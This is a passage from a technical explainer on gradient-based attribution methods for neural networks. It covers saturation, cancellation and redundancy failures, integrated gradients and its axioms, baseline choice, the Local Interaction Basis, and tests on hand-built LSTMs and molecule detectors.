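The estimate can also fail when exactly one input is on, because the sum s is then 1, where the neuron's ReLU bends and has no derivative. Software usually sets ReLU's derivative to 0 there. OR's derivative is therefore 1 if the network computes s − ReLU(s − 1), and 0 if it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s). Removing the active input lowers the output by 1 in both networks, so only the first gets the right score. Trained networks rarely sit exactly on a bend, but networks with hand-written whole-number weights often do.

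### What the hidden terms show

XOR's output is the sum of two terms, s and −2 ReLU(s − 1). At a = b = 1 the terms equal 2 and −2, which sum to the correct output of 0. The output is linear in each term, so these values are also the terms' scores, and both scores are exact. Removing the first term would change the output to −2, and removing the second would change it to 2.

These two scores describe the mechanism well: one path adds the inputs, and the other subtracts 2 when both are on. The input scores don't show this because each combines the two paths. Input a contributes 1 through the sum and −2 through the neuron, so it scores −1. OR has the same structure with a smaller correction, although it seemed to ignore its inputs. Its hidden terms score 2 and −1. AND has only the neuron, which scores 1.

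Attribution can still miss a hidden neuron that contributes by staying off. In the other version of OR, the neuron is ReLU(1 − s), which is 0 when both inputs are on. With a baseline of zero, its score and its exact effect are then both 0. But when both inputs are off, the neuron is 1 and cancels the constant term, so the network correctly outputs 0. Measuring the contribution of such a neuron requires a baseline from an input on which it is active. With its value at a = b = 0 as the baseline, the score is −1 × (0 − 1) = 1, which is the correct effect of that replacement.

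### Cancellation between paths

A part can push the output up along one path and down along another. If the two effects cancel exactly, removing the part changes nothing, and a score of zero is correct. The estimate fails when they almost cancel. Consider

y = 10x − 10 ReLU(x − 0.1)

At x = 1 the direct path contributes 10 and the neuron contributes −9, so the output is 1. Setting x to zero lowers the output to 0, an effect of 1. The derivative is 10 − 10 = 0, so the score is also 0. The estimate is exact for the direct path, but for the path through the neuron it gives −10 instead of −9, an error of 11 per cent. Because the two paths nearly cancel, this error is as large as the total effect.

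As in the first example, the output here is flat as a function of x, but no unit is saturated. The neuron is active and well away from its bend, and the flatness appears only when the two paths combine. Checking each activation function for saturation would therefore miss the flatness.

Kramár and colleagues named cancellation between direct and indirect effects as the other common cause of false negatives. In a transformer, a part's direct effect travels along the residual stream to the output, and its indirect effect passes through later layers. When the two have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small relative error in the indirect effect can make the estimate orders of magnitude smaller than the true total.

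As evidence, they compared direct effects with total effects for neurons in Pythia-12B. If the direct effect is much larger than the total, later layers must have cancelled most of it. Among the false negatives that their correction for cancellation repaired, two of the three most serious had ratios of direct to total effect of 5.35 and 12.2. The median ratio was 0.77 among parts that had any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so a conflict between direct and indirect effects can't explain its false negative. The affected parts also varied with the prompts, and the correction helped less when they averaged over many prompts.

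*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues that gradient-based methods in general fail to accurately capture conflicts between features that pull a prediction in opposite directions. XOR is a small example, since its input scores show a net effect but not the two opposing contributions behind it.

### Cancellation over a dataset

Averaging scores over many inputs can also hide effects. In XOR, for example, removing a lowers the output by 1 when only a is on, raises it by 1 when both inputs are on, and does nothing when a is already off. The average effect over the four possible inputs is (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0, although a affects the output every time it is on. Exact ablation has this problem as much as the estimate does. Averaging the absolute values gives ½ instead.

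The result of comparing estimates with true effects depends on whether researchers take absolute values before or after averaging. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of their estimates, but they define a part's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. By these definitions, XOR's input a would have a true contribution of 0 and an estimated one of ½ even if every estimate were perfect, so it would look like a false positive only because of how the two quantities are defined.

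Averaging over prompts also dilutes rare effects. Kramár and colleagues saw a few parts that had a substantial effect on only one prompt, for instance because they responded to a particular name. Such parts get a low average contribution whatever the sign of their effect. That may suit a researcher looking for a general mechanism, but not one trying to explain the prediction for that name.

### Redundancy

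OR is the simplest case of redundancy. The same formula works for any number of inputs. With ten inputs on, s is 10 and the output is 1. Ablating any single input has no effect on the output, and neither does ablating any group of up to nine. Testing pairs would therefore reveal redundancy between two parts but not among three.

Edin and colleagues found the same structure inside attention and named it attention self-repair. In their example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. If an ablation suppresses the attention score of the first position, softmax moves its weight to the second, which also has value 1, and the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if the ablation suppresses both scores, which moves the weight to the third position.

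The gradient for an attention score shows why it vanishes. Write aⱼ for the attention score of position j, sⱼ for its weight, z for the model's output, and gⱼ for the derivative of z with respect to the weight sⱼ. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other positions. Raising one attention score takes weight away from the others, so only differences between positions matter. In the example, the g values are 1, 1 and 0. For the first position the formula gives 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0.

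This zero has a different cause from the one in a saturated softmax. At a weight of 0.5, s(1 − s) is at its largest, so the softmax responds most strongly to a change in score. But the change only shifts attention between positions with the same content. Recalculating the softmax exactly instead of using its derivative fixes the saturated case, but here it would still give zero, because changing one attention score has no effect on the output.

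Edin and colleagues compare the situation to a firing squad, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have been fatal. If only one soldier had held fire, the prisoner would still have died, so each soldier looks innocent when considered alone. Their responsibility becomes clear only when we ask what would have happened if both had held fire.

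They then looked for self-repair in language models, among the most important 1 per cent of attention weights. They found it on every input, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and the dataset. Those counts depend on cut-offs chosen to get a manageable set of cases, so the effects of ablation are more informative. In these cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together consistently changed the output by more than the sum of their separate effects.

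Other parts of a transformer compensate too. Removing one part usually makes the residual stream smaller, so layer normalisation scales up what remains and masks some of the removal's effect. Edin and colleagues also cite earlier work on backup heads, which take over when another head stops working.

Edin and colleagues argue that whether the joint effect is the correct one depends on the causal question. The joint effect of several attention scores is relevant if a change earlier in the network would alter them all at once, while the effect of a single score is relevant if the change would alter only that score. Working out which case applies gets harder with depth, because the number of paths between two parts of the network grows exponentially.

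### How often the estimate is wrong in practice

Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter outside constructed examples. In a forum discussion of *attribution based parameter decomposition*, Braun and colleagues' method for splitting a network's weights into components, one reader said they had considered a similar method but doubted that gradients were accurate enough. The developers replied that they had tried ablating components one at a time in earlier versions and noticed little difference, but had tested this mostly on a small model with hand-written weights. They still expected plain gradients to fall short on larger models or other architectures.

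Another commenter reported that in their experience with transformers and with Mamba, a different kind of language model, gradient scores were almost identical to ablation effects, especially with integrated gradients. This commenter thought the hard part was interpreting the scores. The first reader replied that saturated softmax was a predictable and serious exception. They argued that a network saturates its attention where it has learned to do something reliably, so the method would miss some of the network's most important structure. But they did not know how often this happens in current language models.

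Measurements generally support gradient-based rankings, with some important exceptions. *FlyHack* (2026) compares gradient scores with the effects of ablating every connection individually in a vision model whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 when both methods used a baseline of zero. When the scores used zero but the ablations used a different replacement value, the correlation fell to 0.19. It rose to 0.88 when the scores used that replacement value too. In this model, the mismatched baseline lowered the correlation far more than the linear approximation did.

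The estimate is less reliable in language models. Zhang and Wang tested 3,600 pairs of components and prompts in Pythia-410M, a smaller relative of Pythia-12B. Their reported detection rates imply that the estimate was off by more than half in roughly one case in six. In GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects on a task much like the example with John and Mary. It missed a head that detects repeated words. The estimate for that head was 4.4 times too small, so it ranked 27th instead of 7th. Recognising the repeated name is an essential step in the task, but a circuit built from the top 20 estimates would have left this head out.

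How often the estimate fails also depends on the type of component. Kramár and colleagues found many failures among queries and keys, but few enough among neurons that they recommend uncorrected attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many prompts. The comparison that the developers described on the forum therefore provides little evidence about attention, since their toy models have no attention layers.

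All these comparisons use the effects of single ablations as the correct answer, so they can detect saturation and cancellation between paths but not redundancy. For example, when both inputs to OR are on, the scores and the single-ablation effects agree because both are zero.

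## Averaging the gradient along a path, and the bases built from it

Gradient attribution takes the derivative at a single point, so it fails when the output has already levelled off there. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over the whole way from the baseline instead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* brought the method to deep learning from economics, where it is a rule for splitting the cost of a project among its participants. For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of the i-th entry of x is

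IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. At any α, every entry has covered the same fraction of its own distance. The integral is the average derivative along this line.

Integrated gradients gives the correct effect in the saturation example. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) levels off at x = 1, so at x = 2 gradient attribution gives 0 when the effect is 1. On the line from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. For the saturated attention score of 8, integrated gradients also gives the exact effect, 0.4997, whereas gradient attribution gave 0.0027. When only one part changes, integrated gradients always equals the ablation effect, so any disagreement with single ablations comes from changing several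 parts at once.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring this sum within 5 per cent of the integral, and recommends checking that the scores add up to the change in the output. This check can show whether there are enough points, but not whether a score is misleading, because the exact scores also add up to that change.

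### Why a straight line

Other paths from the baseline to the input also produce scores that add up to the change in output, but the scores can differ. For example, min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, equals 1 at a = 3 and b = 1. On the straight line from zero, b is always smaller, so it gets the whole output of 1 and a gets 0. If b is raised to its full value before a, a gets 1 and b gets 0, because the output rises only when a does. The Shapley value, another rule from economics, averages over every order of switching the inputs on one at a time, and gives each input ½. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* concedes that, for this function, choosing between the straight-line and Shapley scores seems somewhat subjective.

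The case for the straight line therefore rests on axioms, which are properties that any reasonable score should have. The most common are these:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output's change from the baseline.
- Linearity: if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy: an input that the function ignores gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

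*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* cites a 2004 theorem about cost sharing by Eric Friedman as proof that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some route, satisfy all four axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. Friedman considered costs that never fall as demand grows, and shares that are never negative. Under those conditions, a rule that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy must be an average over monotone paths, on which no input ever moves back towards its baseline. A network's output can fall as its inputs grow, so its scores must be allowed to be negative, and methods that use paths that double back then satisfy the axioms too. Lundstrom and colleagues recover the result by adding another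 axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if raising the inputs towards their actual values never lowers the output.

That still leaves many monotone paths. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argued that only the straight line treats interchangeable inputs equally, but other researchers found counterexamples, which are straight when two inputs match and bend otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove several corrected versions of the uniqueness claim. One assumes completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity roughly means that if the output is never more sensitive to one input than to another, the first can't receive a higher score per unit of displacement. They still think a single best attribution method is unlikely to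 exist.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a different extra axiom for hidden layers in *Interpretability*, a 2024 forum post. A layer's activations form a vector, which any set of perpendicular axes can describe. Suppose the baseline is zero and the axes are rotated so that the first one points along the activation vector. All the other coordinates are then zero, and the post argues that the first coordinate should receive the entire attribution.

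The post's proof sketch uses a function designed to penalise any detour. Let u be the distance along the activation vector and v the distance to one side of it, and let

F(u, v) = u × exp(−kv²)

where k is a positive constant. Every path starts at u = 0 and ends at u = U, with v = 0 at both ends, so the scores must add up to U. The score of u is the integral of exp(−kv²) over u, which leaves v with

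∫ (1 − exp(−kv²)) du

On a monotone path u never decreases, so this is positive, rather than the zero v should get, if the path ever leaves the straight line. Averaging over several paths doesn't help because positive scores can't cancel.

The sketch relies on Friedman's theorem, so it needs the positivity axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues supplied. It also assumes that the path remains the same curve when the axes rotate. A method that chose a new monotone path in the rotated coordinates would pass the test however it chose that path, because v starts and ends at zero and so must stay at zero along any monotone path.

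### AND and OR become indistinguishable

The three logic gates illustrate a drawback of averaging. With both inputs on and a baseline of zero, the sum s = a + b rises from 0 to 2 along the line. The neuron ReLU(s − 1) is off for the first half of the line and on for the second.

| Gate at a = b = 1 | Derivative in the first half, then the second | Integrated gradients for a and b | Gradient attribution for a and b |
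|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, then 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| OR | 1, then 0 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| XOR | 1, then −1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

Gradient attribution gave AND, OR and XOR different scores, each equal to the effect of removing one input. Integrated gradients gives AND and OR the same scores and makes XOR's inputs seem to do nothing. It does improve on gradient attribution for OR, whose inputs no longer look irrelevant.

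No path can fix this while giving interchangeable inputs the same score. If the scores must also add up to the output's change, each input gets half of that change, regardless of the path. The Shapley value meets both requirements, so it gives the same scores. Switching on a first and b second does separate the gates, with scores of (0, 1) for AND, (1, 0) for OR and (1, −1) for XOR, but it treats two interchangeable inputs differently.

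The scores at (1, 0) and (1, 1) together identify the gate, because when only a is on, its score is 0 for AND and 1 for both OR and XOR. Scoring one layer at a time also identifies it. Each input contributes ½ to the neuron in all three gates, but the neuron contributes 1 to AND, −1 to OR and −2 to XOR.

The scores also depend on inputs that the gate may never receive. The network ReLU(2a + b − 2) computes AND correctly on all four valid inputs, but its scores at a = b = 1 are ⅔ and ⅓ instead of the original network's ½ and ½. This doesn't violate implementation invariance because the two networks disagree on other inputs. At a = ½ and b = 1, the original network outputs ½ and the new one outputs 0. But a researcher who cares only about valid inputs would still get different explanations for two correct AND gates.

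### Networks where averaging changes nothing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that for a function homogeneous of degree k, with k at least 1, and a baseline of zero,

IGᵢ = (1/k) × xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

If a function is homogeneous of degree k, scaling the input by α scales the derivative by αᵏ⁻¹. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input divided by k. A ReLU network without biases has degree 1 in its inputs, so for it integrated gradients is exactly gradient × input. Hesse and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because one backward pass through their networks gives scores that satisfy the axioms. In their experiments, removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little.

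Integrated gradients also repeats the errors of gradient × input. The network for min(a, b) has no biases, so at a = 3 and b = 1 integrated gradients still wrongly assigns zero to a. In the network that returns the larger number, a still scores 3, although its effect is 2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires a nonzero score for an input that changes the output only when that input alone differs from the baseline, and here both inputs differ.

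The factor 1/k does matter for weights. In the chain with weights 1, 2 and 4, gradient × weight scored each weight 8, its exact effect, but the scores summed to three times the output. Integrated gradients scores each weight 8/3, so the scores sum to the output, but each is a third of the weight's effect.

Averaging could fix the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), only because the biases, the two constants in the function, stay at 1 while x moves. If the constant is treated as another part, c, with its own baseline of zero, the function becomes c − ReLU(c − x). At c = 1 and x = 2, the ReLU stays off as both shrink together toward zero, so c gets the whole score of 1 and x again gets 0.

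Counting the constant as a part has the opposite effect on the gates. AND's inputs score 1 each and its constant scores −1; OR's inputs score 0 each and its constant scores 1; XOR's inputs score −1 each and its constant scores 2. The input scores again match those of gradient attribution, so the gates can be told apart and every score matches a single ablation. Neither way of handling constants is better in both examples.

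Integrated gradients can also be undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(a, b) when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is zero. The whole line from the baseline to the input lies along the function's bend, where the gradient doesn't exist. Software still returns an answer, usually by setting ReLU's derivative at the bend to 0. The two-neuron network for max(a, b) then scores both inputs ½, while b + ReLU(a − b) scores them 0 and 1. The two networks compute the same function, so implementation invariance fails in practice at this point.

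### Choosing a baseline

An entry equal to its baseline always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline and a patient's reading are both zero, blood sugar scores zero, although such a reading would be fatal. Likewise, with a black baseline, black pixels in an image score zero even when they make up the object.

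The article compares several alternatives without concluding that any one is best: the image furthest from the original in pixel values, a blurred copy, random noise, and real training images. Averaging the scores over many random or real baselines avoids missing pixels because they match a single baseline's colour, but it requires choosing a distribution of baselines instead. In a test that deleted the highest-scoring pixels and measured how fast the prediction weakened, training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did especially well when pixels were deleted by blurring, so the results partly depend on whether the baseline and the deletion method remove information in the same way.

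Changing the baseline is enough to separate the gates. If the four input pairs are equally common, each input has a mean of ½. From a baseline of (½, ½) to (1, 1), s goes from 1 to 2 and the neuron is on throughout, so each input scores ½ for AND, 0 for OR and −½ for XOR. This path avoids averaging the two slopes that made AND and OR look alike, but it starts from a point that is not in the truth table.

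Apollo Research points out another problem with using means as baselines when scores have to connect several layers. Suppose a ReLU's input is −1 or 1 equally often, so its mean input is 0 and its mean output is ½. When the input is 1, the score going into the ReLU is 1, because the output of 1 is measured from ReLU(0) = 0. In the next layer, the same output is measured from its mean of ½, which leaves only ½ to distribute. A zero baseline causes the same problem for functions such as the sigmoid, which doesn't return zero at zero. Apollo Research found no principled way to choose a baseline.

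### Averages over data, and whether scores should add up

Scores for one input are weak evidence of which directions in a hidden layer matter in general. By Apollo Research's axiom, the only direction that matters on a single input is that of the activation vector, so each input would get its own feature. Finding reusable features requires many inputs, but positive and negative scores can cancel in a plain average.

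Apollo Research therefore uses the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared score. Over the four possible inputs, an input's RMS score is 0.25 for AND, 0.56 for OR and 0.50 for XOR, so all three gates show a connection. The RMS also gives rare effects more weight than an average of absolute values does. A score of 1 on one input in ten thousand and 0 on the rest gives an RMS of 0.01 and an average of 0.0001. However, squaring removes the sign, and the results no longer satisfy completeness. Apollo Research reports no case in which an obviously important connection scored zero in a well-chosen basis.

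One reader of the post was sceptical of integrated gradients as a whole and doubted that completeness was worth having. The reader saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline and thought no sensible method could deliver completeness. An author replied tentatively that scores without such a bound hardly seem to be attributions. The gates are evidence for the reader's view when the two inputs are the only parts, because scores that match single ablations then don't add up. Counting the constant as a part gives scores that match single ablations and also add up. Completeness is also useful for bookkeeping, such as working out what share of a feature came from each feature in the previous layer.

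Another objection was that integrated gradients is slower than ablation, which is true for a single connection. But measuring all connections between two layers of d features each would take about d² forward passes with ablation, according to the replies. Integrated gradients needs a number of passes proportional to d times the number of points on the line.

### What complete scores cannot reveal

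Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that completeness has a price for any question about small changes to an input. Three one-input functions illustrate the problem at x = 2, with a baseline of zero:

| Function | Slope at x = 2 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 |
| x/2 | ½ | 1 |
| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1) | −1 | 1 |

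All three go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 2, so every complete method must give them the same score. That score doesn't show whether a small increase in x would raise the output.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Completeness here allows a distribution of baselines, so the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over that distribution. Linearity has a narrower meaning than before. It requires that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature gets the same score as it would from its own function alone.

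The two assumptions concern the interval within a distance δ of a feature j's value xⱼ. First, the feature must be able to take values on both sides of this interval, and the baseline distribution must give some probability to a surrounding range outside it. Second, for any behaviour under test, the class of models must contain every model that follows that behaviour inside the interval, whatever values the other features take, and is continuous and linear in two pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition for piecewise linear behaviours.

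Now choose any two behaviours inside the interval, such as rising and falling, and any test that uses only the scores to decide between them. Let specificity be the test's lowest probability of accepting the first behaviour among all models that have it, and sensitivity its lowest probability of rejecting the first among all models that have the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip meets this bound exactly, so no such test can beat guessing in the worst case. The proof uses the same reasoning as the table. The models can have any behaviour outside the interval, so for any chosen behaviour inside the interval and any score, some model has that behaviour and receives that score.

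The score of 1 is the correct effect of setting x to zero for all three functions, so this doesn't show that integrated gradients gives wrong results for ablations. Bilodeau and colleagues ask about changes close to the actual value, and they prove that the plain gradient gives the correct answer when those changes are small enough. The theorem also concerns the worst model in a class, and training might rarely produce such models.

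To address that, they also prove an average-case result for the very simple functions axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline distribution for which the average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 25 and 50 per cent. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attribution methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

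They propose querying the model directly instead. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90 per cent of cases where a 5 per cent change in the features moves the output by over 1 per cent. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a negative result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

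### The Local Interaction Basis

Scores between layers are only as informative as the features they connect, and single neurons often mix several features. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find better features by rotating and rescaling the axes of each layer. They hoped to represent the network as a sparse graph of features, with clear groups of features that work together. Their method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which rules out superposition.

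The method first rewrites the network as a simple chain of layers. In a transformer, this means including the residual stream in each layer. The method also folds the biases into the weights by adding an activation that always equals 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues next find the principal components of a layer's activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them over a dataset. They subtract the mean, rotate the axes to these directions, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to a variance of 1.

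A direction can have high variance even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, one with variance 100 that has no effect on later layers, and one with variance 1 that determines the output. Principal component analysis ranks the unused one first. The second rotation therefore uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every feature in the next layer with respect to every direction in this one. The researchers compute a Jacobian for every data point, stack them into one tall matrix, and find its right singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions in the current layer, ordered by the total squared response of the next layer to small steps along them.

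The singular vectors become the new axes. Directions with no effect on the next layer are removed, and the others are scaled by their singular values, so that influential features are larger. In the example, the derivative for the first activation is zero everywhere, so only the second remains. Each layer's axes depend on the next layer's features, so the procedure starts at the last layer, where it uses only principal components, and works backwards.

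This step uses plain derivatives at the data points, so saturation can distort its results. For example, an attention score that switches a head by moving between 8 and −8 has a derivative of only 0.00034 at both values, or about 0.003 after rescaling to a variance of 1. The most important direction in the layer could therefore rank near the bottom.

Bushnaq and colleagues draw an edge between each pair of features in adjacent layers and weight it by the RMS of its integrated gradients. For ReLU layers they skip the averaging and evaluate the derivative only at the actual activations, so these edges are ordinary gradient attributions. The folded biases make this exact, for the reason Hesse and colleagues gave.

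An ablation test then measures how many edges the network needs to keep a chosen level of accuracy. To remove one edge, the researchers compute the receiving feature with the sending feature set to zero, but use the sending feature's true value for all other receiving features. They rank the edges by weight and remove as many as they can, starting with the lowest, without falling below that accuracy. A poor ranking would remove important edges early and make the network look more densely connected than it is, so the result depends on both the basis and the scores.

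Finally, the researchers sort the features into modules with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in graphs. The algorithm looks for groups with more connection strength inside them than chance would predict, using the logarithm of each edge's weight.

### Results on small networks

The first test used five one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They differed only in their random starting weights, and all were perfectly accurate. Networks trained on this task represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a good basis should give each frequency its own features. The baseline was principal components alone.

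The Local Interaction Basis was better than principal components at leaving out directions that the network doesn't use. Across the five models, the researchers counted 14 apparently irrelevant features among the first 25 between attention and the neurons when they used principal components, and 3 when they used the Local Interaction Basis. They counted by inspecting graphs by eye, so the numbers are rough.

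It did not separate the frequencies more cleanly. The researchers took the ten most important features in each layer and counted those for which a single wave explained over 90 per cent of the variance.

| Model | Local Interaction Basis | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 |

The advantage comes entirely from the last model. Results for sparsity were also mixed. The new basis always needed fewer edges across attention to keep 99.9 per cent accuracy, but it needed fewer across the neurons in only three of the five models. In one comparison, it needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the neurons. An earlier variant that aligned each layer with the final output instead of the next layer needed 131 and 82.

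In the clearest model, which the researchers say they cherry-picked, the modules mostly separated the frequencies 49, 38 and 36. They had to adjust a setting of the community-detection algorithm to get this result, and the groups were less clear in the other models. They concluded that their search for modules was not reliable.

The method did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The five networks each had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified only 46.6 to 48.4 per cent of images correctly, compared with about 41 per cent for a linear classifier on the pixels. The new basis needed fewer edges than principal components did in every layer of every network. In the network examined most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

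It also isolated a recognisable feature, a single direction in each layer that accounted for almost all of the network's ability to tell animals from vehicles. Principal components spread this ability over several directions. The researchers measured separation as the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. The full network reached 0.946, and the single direction in its last layer reached 0.932.

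The animal or vehicle label explained only 54 per cent of the variance along this direction, so the direction might have had a second function. To check, the researchers set the feature on each image to its average for the correct group, and accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. Some improvement was expected because the intervention gives the network part of the answer. But the result does show that the direction controls the distinction between animals and vehicles, which a correlation with the label could not show.

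### Results on language models

The method didn't make GPT-2 Small or the much smaller TinyStories-1M easier to understand. The first four directions in GPT-2 Small were clear because about 97 per cent of their variance depended on a word's position in the text, but most others had no consistent meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its moderate responses. Principal components were about as interpretable as the method's directions.

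The graph of GPT-2 Small also remained dense. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the edges before the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by 0.1, which they consider a relatively large increase. The new basis was slightly sparser in some layers. On TinyStories-1M it was consistently sparser across attention and the neurons, but the researchers judged that a similar gain on GPT-2 Small, raising the share of removable edges from about 80 per cent to about 90, would not make a qualitative difference. They found no evidence of modules in the language models' graphs.

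Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the assumption about dimensions is the cause. A rotation of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream can produce at most 768 directions, however good the scores are. They found it easier to interpret the features from sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

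*The Local Interaction Basis* proposed extending its method to cases with more features than dimensions. Bushnaq and Braun, who had both worked on that paper, then turned from activations to weights in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which computes its attribution scores from plain gradients rather than gradients averaged along a path.

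## Tests on networks whose circuits are known

Ablation can show whether a score is accurate but, as the OR gate example showed, not whether it identifies the parts that perform the computation. Networks with a known mechanism allow a more direct test. Results so far range from near-perfect to no better than chance, sometimes for the same method on two networks that solve the same task.

### Hand-built networks that read strings

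Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) by hand. An LSTM reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the cell state, from each step to the next. The four networks solve three tasks without error:

- Counting: does a string of a's and b's contain more a's than b's? The network keeps one counter, which rises by a fixed amount at each a and falls by the same amount at each b.
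- Subsequences: does a string contain an a with a b somewhere after it, or likewise b and c, c and d, or d and c? One network answers by counting symbols. Another steps through the states of a finite automaton, a machine whose only memory is its current state.
- Brackets: which closing bracket must come next? The network stores the unclosed brackets in order.

Hao scored each symbol with five methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. Occlusion replaces a symbol's input vector with zeros and measures the change in the output, so it is an exact ablation. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing it among the units that contributed to it.

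No method gave the expected explanation on all four networks. Gradient × input and integrated gradients came closest, since both fully matched expectations on the counting task, with positive scores for a and negative scores for b. The plain gradient gave every symbol a score of zero on that task. Each symbol's input vector has one entry per letter, and the derivatives for the a and b entries are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added. Multiplying the derivatives by the input before adding them keeps only the one for the letter that is present.

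On the bracket task, all three gradient-based methods gave every symbol a score of zero, because the network heavily saturates the unit that stores the latest bracket. For integrated gradients this must be a numerical error, because its exact scores sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input (completeness), so they can't all be zero when the output changes. The software probably sampled no points in the very narrow part of the path where the output switches. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output would have revealed the error.

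Even exact ablation gave a misleading result on the automaton network. The string aacb contains a followed by b, so a good explanation would highlight both a's and the b but not the c. Gradient × input highlighted only the last symbol, and integrated gradients showed no clear pattern. Occlusion gave the c a nonzero score because replacing it with a vector of zeros resets the automaton to its starting state, which erases the memory of the a's and changes the output. The score measures the effect of this replacement correctly, but the zero baseline removes information about more than one symbol.

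To compare the methods numerically, Hao took 100 random strings that contained at least one of the subsequences, deleted the highest-scoring symbol from each, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no subsequence was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string deleted, and a lower percentage is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
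| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients performs close to the best possible level on the counter network and close to random on the automaton network, although the two networks give the same answer to every string. It also gives visibly different scores for three versions of the counter network whose counter movements per symbol differ by less than 0.001. This doesn't violate implementation invariance in theory, because the three functions are not exactly equal, but the property offers little protection in practice.

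### Hand-built networks that read molecules

The 14 molecule detectors that Matuszek and colleagues built are graph neural networks, in which each atom repeatedly receives messages from the atoms bonded to it. The correct explanation of a positive answer is the set of atoms that make up the pattern. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

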